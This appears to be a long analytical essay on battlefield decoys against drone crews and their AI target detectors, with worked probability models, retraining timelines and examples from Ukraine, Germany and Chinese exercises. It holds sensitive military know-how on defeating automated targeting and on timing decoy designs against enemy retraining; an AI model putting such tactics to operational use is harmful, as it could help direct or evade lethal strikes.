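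Moving vehicles leave traces that a stationary decoy lacks. During an exercise in Germany in spring 2026, dust gave away American armoured vehicles to Ukrainian drone crews, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's drones crushed a US armored brigade in a war game*. A parked dummy tank would have raised no dust. Army Recognition's *U.S. Army uses plywood tank decoys in Hawaii* reports that soldiers there bolted plywood tank silhouettes onto Humvees and pickup trucks in November 2025. The silhouettes represented enemy tanks in training, but they combine outline and movement more cheaply than most decoys. Uncrewed vehicles could do the same without risking a driver. Trevithick (2026), in *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army*, reports that deception is becoming one of the main tasks of uncrewed vehicles in the Army's new concept of operations.

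A human operator can judge whether all these clues make sense together. Two American air-defence officers, writing for the Modern War Institute, describe a Russian drone crew that looks for a Patriot system's launcher, generator and radar. A perfect dummy launcher alone might not convince such a crew. Ukrainian soldiers also stay near their decoys to move the pieces around. After a strike, they tend to the decoys as if the loss were real, which encourages the Russians to believe they hit a Patriot. A detector that looks for launchers in single frames would ignore most of this activity.

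### Where the demands conflict

Some changes that help a decoy deceive one sensor make it less convincing to another. A computed pattern that raises a detector's score may look absurd to an operator, and a flat print like those Britain sends to Ukraine gives off no engine heat. Metallised fabric would strengthen the radar echo, but shiny metal gives off little heat radiation and reflects the cold sky, so a thermal camera may show the surface as much colder than painted steel.

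Radio emissions can help or harm a decoy, depending on how the real unit behaves. The emitters in Germany worked because the opposing force expected artillery to transmit. Ukraine's Patriot crews keep their emissions to a minimum, which the Modern War Institute article says makes decoys more plausible. A silent dummy is then believable, but one that transmitted constantly might give itself away.

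Deciding whether to keep crews near a decoy is harder. People and fresh tracks make a position look occupied, but people near a target meant to attract fire may die. Ukrainian teams stay near their decoys, while Dolan recommends that soldiers withdraw several hundred metres once the false command post is working and operate its radios by cable. Withdrawing protects them, but a drone operator who watches long enough may notice that nobody leaves the tent.

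A decoy also has to be easy to find without seeming to invite an attack. Captain Charles O'Hagan of the 101st told DefenseScoop that the electronic decoys would have been useless if they had been too obvious. A dummy howitzer in an open field with no camouflage net has the same problem. It may earn a high detector score because it is exposed in a way that no sensible crew would leave a real gun.

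### How realistic is realistic enough?

American officers disagree about how good a decoy has to be. The 2026 Modern War Institute article argues for "good enough" decoys of medium fidelity. Russian bloggers may notice wooden missiles or the wrong generator in footage of a strike, but by then the decoy has already drawn the strike. The article lists weapons with automatic target recognition among the reasons to build such decoys, but cites no test against any of them. It also concedes that some conflicts would require very high fidelity.

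Dolan sets a higher standard for a false command post, which should withstand both radio and visual checks. The 3rd Infantry Division goes further, with a spokesperson telling DefenseScoop that its decoy command post should imitate as many as possible of the Army's nine forms of contact, which include visual and electronic contact.

In an article on radio decoys published around 2019 in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, Marine captain Walker Mills wrote that new decoys must be more sophisticated than old inflatables, but he also wrote that decoys "do not need to stand up to rigorous examination". These statements are consistent if "sophisticated" means imitating the signal the enemy is looking for, without copying it in fine detail. Mills's examples include pilots in the 1990s who bombed boards and bed sheets arranged to look like tanks. Those pilots had no small drones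 to send for a second look, so this example may overstate how well crude decoys would work now.

Part of the disagreement comes from different aims. Ryan and Singer (2025), in *The Future of Deception in War*, distinguish deception that makes the enemy less certain from deception that makes the enemy certain of something false. Mills mostly wants to make the enemy less certain, which a crude decoy can do by adding one more thing to check. Glonek's brigade wanted the opposing force to believe that a particular gun position was real and fire at it. For such cases, Ryan and Singer cite a NATO principle that the enemy must be able to verify the false story with its own sensors in the time available.

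The exercises suggest that covering every sensor the enemy uses matters more than perfecting the decoy for one of them. The howitzers in Germany were ordinary inflatables, and adding an emitter evidently helped more than finer detail would have. CSIS's *Why the Army Needs Deception Groups* draws the same lesson from the Second World War, when a US unit known as the Ghost Army combined inflatable tanks with fake radio traffic and recorded engine noise. But no wartime case or exercise tested a combined decoy and a single-sensor one against the same opponent. The Louisiana and Germany exercises come closest to such a comparison, but their opponents differed as well as their decoys.

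### One decoy and three checks

A made-up example shows how much depends on the enemy's rules. Suppose a dummy truck passes the drone's detector on 80% of approaches, the human operator on 50% and a thermal camera on 60%. Passing means that the check treats the dummy as a real truck. If the enemy strikes only when all three agree, and the three err independently, then:

chance of a strike = 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

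The dummy draws a strike on 24% of approaches, although no single check catches it more than half the time. Tuning it until the detector accepted it every time would raise the strike rate only to 30%.

Real errors are rarely independent. Sagging fabric may make the detector and the operator reject the dummy on the same approaches. Strong sunshine may do the opposite, by warming the dummy enough to pass the thermal check while showing every wrinkle to the operator. If the rejections overlap as much as possible, the other two checks accept the dummy every time the operator does, and the chance of a strike reaches its maximum of 50%, because the operator rejects the dummy on the other half of approaches. If they overlap as little as possible, the chance falls to zero, because the three failure rates of 20%, 50% and 40% add up to 110%, enough for at least one check to fail the dummy on every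 approach.

Automation bias would raise the figure. Suppose the operator accepts the dummy 60% of the time when the detector has marked it as a truck, but only 10% of the time otherwise. The operator's overall acceptance rate is still 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5. If the thermal camera errs independently of both, the chance that the dummy passes all three is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 29%.

Now suppose that any one alert triggers a strike, as a radio signal did in Louisiana. The dummy escapes attack only if it fails every check:

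chance of a strike = 1 − (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.96

If the errors are linked, the figure can be from 80% to 100%. An enemy that accepted any two of the three would strike on 70% of approaches if the errors were independent. The table applies the strictest and loosest rules to the original dummy and three invented variations, again assuming independent errors.

| Decoy | Detector | Operator | Thermal camera | All three must agree | Any one is enough |
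|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original dummy | 80% | 50% | 60% | 24% | 96% |
| With a garish computed pattern | 95% | 10% | 60% | 6% | 98% |
| Flat print without heat | 80% | 50% | 10% | 4% | 91% |
| More convincing to people | 80% | 70% | 60% | 34% | 98% |

The garish pattern helps slightly against an enemy who fires on any alert, but it ruins the dummy against one who checks. When all three must agree, improving the weakest result makes the most sense. Adding 15 percentage points to the operator's rate raises the chance of a strike from 24% to 31%, while adding them to the detector's raises it only to 28.5%. When any one alert is enough, the original dummy already does so well that extra realism is hardly worth paying for. An enemy who uses that rule for long will also waste ammunition on sheds and farm trailers.

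A decoy may not need to draw a strike to be useful. In another of Shaw's examples, a three-man team left a dummy bomb on a road during an exercise in Louisiana. The convoy that found it stopped for more than 12 hours to wait for specialists, because nobody could safely assume that the bomb was fake.

The dummy truck should then be judged by how often someone has to examine it. If the detector passes every reported truck to an operator, 20 such dummies produce 16 checks on average. At 30 seconds each, the checks take eight minutes, even if the operator rejects every dummy. That delay could matter. In current wars, artillery lands about eight minutes after the enemy identifies a radio signal, according to an Army training guide quoted by DefenseScoop.

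A decoy meant to waste an operator's attention still needs some realism. An operator who can dismiss an absurdly patterned box in two seconds loses only about half a minute on the same 16 checks. A drone that searches without an operator may still use battery power flying closer to inspect the box.

At the Saber Junction exercise in Germany in August and September 2026, the opposing force set out inflatable vehicles to occupy an American brigade's reconnaissance drones. DroneXL (2026) reported this as the exercise began and did not say whether the decoys worked. The CSIS article proposes ways to measure whether a deception works, such as how often it makes the other side redirect its reconnaissance and how long the other side's analysts take to realise that a target is fake.

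## How long a decoy design works once the enemy retrains

Once the enemy realises that a target is fake, they can use pictures of it to retrain their detector. A decoy that worked for weeks may then fail as soon as the drones receive the new software. How soon that happens probably depends less on computing than on how quickly people notice the fake and label the pictures.

### From a suspicious wreck to a software update

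Retraining often starts when a drone crew checking strike damage sees splintered plywood or limp fabric instead of burning fuel. Someone then searches the stored video for other views of the same decoy, ideally from several heights and in different weather, and marks the decoy in each image.

The developers can give decoys their own class, so that the software reports "decoy howitzer", or treat them as background, so that training penalises the network for reporting a howitzer there. They usually continue training the existing network on a mixture of old and new pictures, because a network trained only on the new ones tends to lose what it learned before. They then check on separate pictures that it still finds real howitzers, and copy the retrained network to the drones. A drone already in a crate near the front keeps the old network until someone updates it.

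In their RAND report, Zhang and colleagues roughly estimated how long such steps take when an attack hides objects. They adapted the observe-orient-decide-act loop, a model of combat decisions by the American air force officer John Boyd, to AI systems under attack. Noticing an attack has no typical duration, because it depends on luck, how often people spot-check the software, and statistical alerts. They estimated that developing a software patch or a new tactic takes days to weeks, sending out the patch takes hours, and training people takes weeks.

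The enemy may take even longer to notice that decoys are fooling its detector. Hayden Moore (2023) writes in *Adaptability of Computer Vision at the Tactical Edge* that changing objects and surroundings can make a deployed model uncertain in its predictions. Falling confidence scores could therefore alert developers to something like the striped trucks. A good decoy doesn't trigger this alert, because the detector gives it a high score. The attackers discover the mistake only by checking what they hit. The plywood howitzer nicknamed Tolya drew at least 14 Lancets, so either the Russian crews didn't notice or the news didn't reach the next crew.

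If the enemy takes three weeks to notice the deception, one week to retrain its model and one day to install the update, the decoy works for 29 days. Retraining twice as fast shortens that only to 25 or 26 days.

### Footage by the million hours

Ukraine's developers now have far more training data than when the RAND report came out. More than 100 companies use the Brave1 Dataroom, a secure collection of data for training and testing military AI, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. But the data the ministry describes are daylight and thermal images of aerial targets, especially Shahed-type drones, so they would help a company that builds interceptors more than one trying to tell a dummy howitzer from a real one.

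Ukraine's Ministry of Defence opened Avengers Labs to Ukrainian companies in 2026. The platform holds 5 million labelled frames of tanks, artillery, air-defence systems, infantry and aircraft, according to the ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. Most come from DELTA, the army's battle-management system, and the ministry keeps adding new ones. The ministry doesn't list decoys among the targets or say how often models are retrained. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, reports that the ministry delays releasing the data to protect soldiers who are still fighting. A company may therefore receive pictures of a new Russian decoy well after troops first find it.

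Raw footage is plentiful. *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026) describes a portal, opened in March, that holds more than two million hours of combat drone footage, with over five terabytes added every day. The 5 million labelled frames in Avengers Labs would make only about 46 hours of video at 30 frames per second. Developers don't need every frame, since neighbouring ones are nearly identical, but the comparison suggests that labelling is the bottleneck.

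Enabled Intelligence, a data-labelling company in Virginia, offers more than half a million hours of labelled drone footage from Ukraine, according to DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026). The company's head, Peter Kant, expects this to shorten training by reducing the work of labelling and checking. He didn't disclose where the footage came from. The archive can't include decoys built after the footage was filmed, so someone still has to find and label each new one.

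Ukraine's collections of combat data help it expose Russian decoys, but its own decoys have to deceive Russian software. In October 2026, Russia's defence ministry announced a similar platform that gives drone developers access to combat data. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026) that more than 40 organisations had joined. Neither side seems to have published how long it takes to get from the first picture of a decoy to a new network on a drone.

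In 2024, US Central Command was looking for tools that would let its own analysts and operators build a new image-recognition model in seven days or less, according to DefenseScoop's *Why Centcom wants ‘self-service’ computer vision for warfighters*. The command's chief data officer, Michael Foster, said users otherwise send a request to developers and wait for a result. Seven days is near the fast end of Zhang and colleagues' "days to weeks", but it was a goal for products that the command had not yet chosen.

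Schuyler Moore, who made the remark about tyres on aircraft, justified the hurry by comparing the time it takes to throw tyres on a plane with the time needed to train a model. Humphreys likewise told the broadcaster RFE/RL that any one paint scheme, such as the stripes on Russian trucks, would work only briefly. A spokesperson for Brave1 said both sides were constantly adapting but wouldn't discuss specifics.

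Moore compares time, but total effort may favour the programmers, because they can copy one update to every drone, while someone has to repaint each truck. Suppose two people can repaint a truck in half a day, and ten people need five days to retrain the network. Repainting 1,000 trucks then takes 1,000 person-days, against 50 for the retraining, but repainting 10 trucks takes only 10. The same arithmetic applies to replacing a decoy design that the enemy has learned.

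### Practising on fakes beforehand

An army can also prepare before it meets the enemy's decoys. In August 2023, a Chinese air force drone regiment added "real and fake targets" to its drills, which its pilots had to tell apart, according to Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*. The article covers this in one sentence, without describing the fakes or how well the pilots did, and the training it describes was for pilots, not a network.

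The drills could still save time in a war. Zhang and colleagues estimate that training people takes weeks and sending out software takes hours, so an army that trains its pilots in peacetime has already done the slower part. Flights over dummies and real vehicles on a range would also produce reliable labels, since the organisers know which is which. Defense One mentions recent Chinese rules on how units collect and label data, but doesn't connect them with the regiment.

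The article also describes an exercise at Zhurihe, in the Gobi Desert, where one side set out decoy guns and imitated the signatures of real units. The other side, which had AI-assisted targeting, fired at them and revealed its own positions, much as the opposing force did in Germany. The side with AI-assisted targeting had lost more than half its firing units when the organisers stopped the exercise. The article doesn't separate the software's mistakes from the officers'.

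Training a detector on home-made decoys helps only if the enemy's decoys have similar flaws. Inflatables from any maker tend to sag, but a detector that has learned to identify one company's decoys by their seams may miss another company's.

### Odd patterns and good copies

Zhang and colleagues measured how well retraining restores a detector's performance, although they used radar images and were trying to hide vehicles. They trained a detector to find ten types of military vehicle, then added a simulated corner reflector to the centre of each vehicle. A corner reflector is a metal shape, here about 30 cm wide, that sends radar waves straight back and appears as a bright spot. The detector's mean average precision across the ten types fell from 57% to 32%. Reflectors scattered at random around the scene had no effect. After retraining on vehicles with reflectors, the detector scored 56%.

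The reflector was easy to learn because it was always the same size and in the same place. A garish computed pattern that appears only on dummies should be similarly easy. The network's response to plain trucks would hardly have to change, so the attackers lose almost nothing by rejecting the decoys.

A decoy that closely copies a real vehicle shares most of its features. If retraining makes the network rely less on those features, its scores for real vehicles fall too. To tell the two apart, the network has to find differences, such as sagging fabric or a barrel that is slightly too thick. How many decoys still fool it depends on how much they overlap with real vehicles after retraining.

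A simple model makes this concrete. Suppose the scores of real vehicles and decoys form two bell curves of equal width, with averages d standard deviations apart (a standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread). If the developers set the threshold so that the detector reports 90% of real vehicles, then:

share of decoys reported = Φ(1.28 − d)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. For decoys with an odd pattern that the network has learned, d might be 3, and the detector reports only 4% of them. It reports 78% of good copies, for which d might be 0.5.

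Retraining raises d only if the pictures show a usable difference between the decoy and a real vehicle. At 1,000 m, when the vehicle is 8 pixels long after the software shrinks the frame, there may be none. A retrained detector could therefore reject a canvas truck at 300 m but still report it as a target at 1,000 m, and the drone would waste time flying closer.

The developers could instead replace the whole network. Zhang and colleagues tested keeping spare networks, each trained on a separate part of the data, in case the enemy obtained the one in use. When the attacker knew nothing about the network, a classifier trained on all the data was right 18% of the time, while classifiers trained on a third of it were right only 10–12% of the time. A replacement might still defeat a computed pattern, since such patterns often fail on networks they were not computed for. It would do little against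 a decoy that closely copies a real vehicle, because the spare has also learned what real vehicles look like.

### 100 real vehicles and 200 decoys

In a hypothetical example, an area contains 100 real vehicles and 200 decoys. A detector identifies 90 of the vehicles and 140 of the decoys as real vehicles, so its precision is 90 ÷ 230, or 39%. After retraining, it identifies 75 vehicles and 40 decoys as real, which raises its precision to 75 ÷ 115, or 65%. But it now misses 25 real vehicles instead of 10.

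Raising the threshold alone could have caused part of that change. The second and fourth rows of the table show the bell-curve model's estimates for two further settings.

| Detector | Real vehicles reported | Decoys reported | Precision | Real vehicles missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 140 | 39% | 10 |
| Original, higher threshold | 75 | 93 | 45% | 25 |
| Retrained | 75 | 40 | 65% | 25 |
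| Retrained, lower threshold | 90 | 81 | 53% | 10 |

The retrained detector reports fewer than half as many decoys as the old one at the same recall. In the model, d rises from about 0.76 to 1.52. The developers can now find as many real vehicles as before with fewer false reports, or cut false reports further but miss more vehicles.

Which detector is better depends on how many drones the attackers have. Suppose they send each drone to a different reported target, chosen at random, and every drone hits. With 100 drones, they destroy about 39 real vehicles using the original detector and 65 using the retrained one at its higher threshold. With 230 drones, they destroy all 90 real vehicles that the original detector reported, but only 75 with the retrained one, because it reports no more than that. The two break even at a little over 190 drones. An attacker with plenty of cheap drones may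 therefore prefer to keep the original detector and accept that many drones will hit decoys.

If people have to check every report, retraining the detector halves their work. The original detector produces 230 reports, most of them false. Zhang and colleagues point out that false alarms can overwhelm staff until they have to ignore the AI system.

The 15 additional missed vehicles are probably those that look most like the decoys, such as trucks parked under loose covers. They would stay hard to detect even if the defenders removed every decoy, at least until the developers lowered the threshold or retrained again.

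### Changing the decoys or the real vehicles

Repainting a decoy helps if the network had learned to reject the paint, but not if it had learned to detect sagging fabric. Variation prolongs a decoy's usefulness only when it alters the features the network uses to identify decoys, and the maker rarely knows which those are. Identical printed decoys are especially vulnerable because every copy has the same photographed dirt and scratches in the same places. Printing from several photographs would remove that clue at little cost.

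Unrelated decoy designs last longer in total when defenders use them one after another instead of all at once. Suppose the enemy records 20 decoy sightings a day, needs 200 separate sightings of a design to learn it, and then takes 20 days to retrain and update its drones. A single design lasts 30 days, so five used in sequence last 150. If defenders set out all five together, the enemy collects only four sightings of each per day and needs 50 days to gather enough, so the designs last 70 days. If the designs share a flaw, such as the same shiny fabric, the enemy may learn from the first design to reject them all.

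Introducing designs one at a time also forces the defenders to keep good designs in storage while real vehicles are being destroyed, and to guess when the current design has stopped working. Strikes on decoys could fall because the enemy has retrained, but also because it is short of drones or the weather is bad. Old designs may become useful again if the enemy's developers leave pictures of them out of later training.

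Developers can't solve the problem by training a detector to accept anything that looks roughly like a truck. De Cubber told RFE/RL that a detector trained on military buses shouldn't identify school buses as military ones. But when a class is defined more narrowly, a small change to a real vehicle is more likely to stop the detector from recognizing it.

Defenders can exploit this by making real vehicles look like the decoys. If the retrained detector rejects dummies because of their loose canvas, loose canvas on real trucks should lower their scores too. Suppose half of the 100 real vehicles in the example get such covers, and the detector then reports them only 20% of the time, as it does decoys. It would report about 48 real vehicles instead of 75. To detect the covered vehicles, the developers would have to make the network ignore the canvas, and more dummies would pass again.

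This works best when the shared feature is cheap and doesn't get in the crew's way. Canvas over a parked truck meets both conditions, but a false wooden barrel on a working howitzer doesn't. Even under canvas, a real truck's warm engine and fresh tracks could reveal that it is real.
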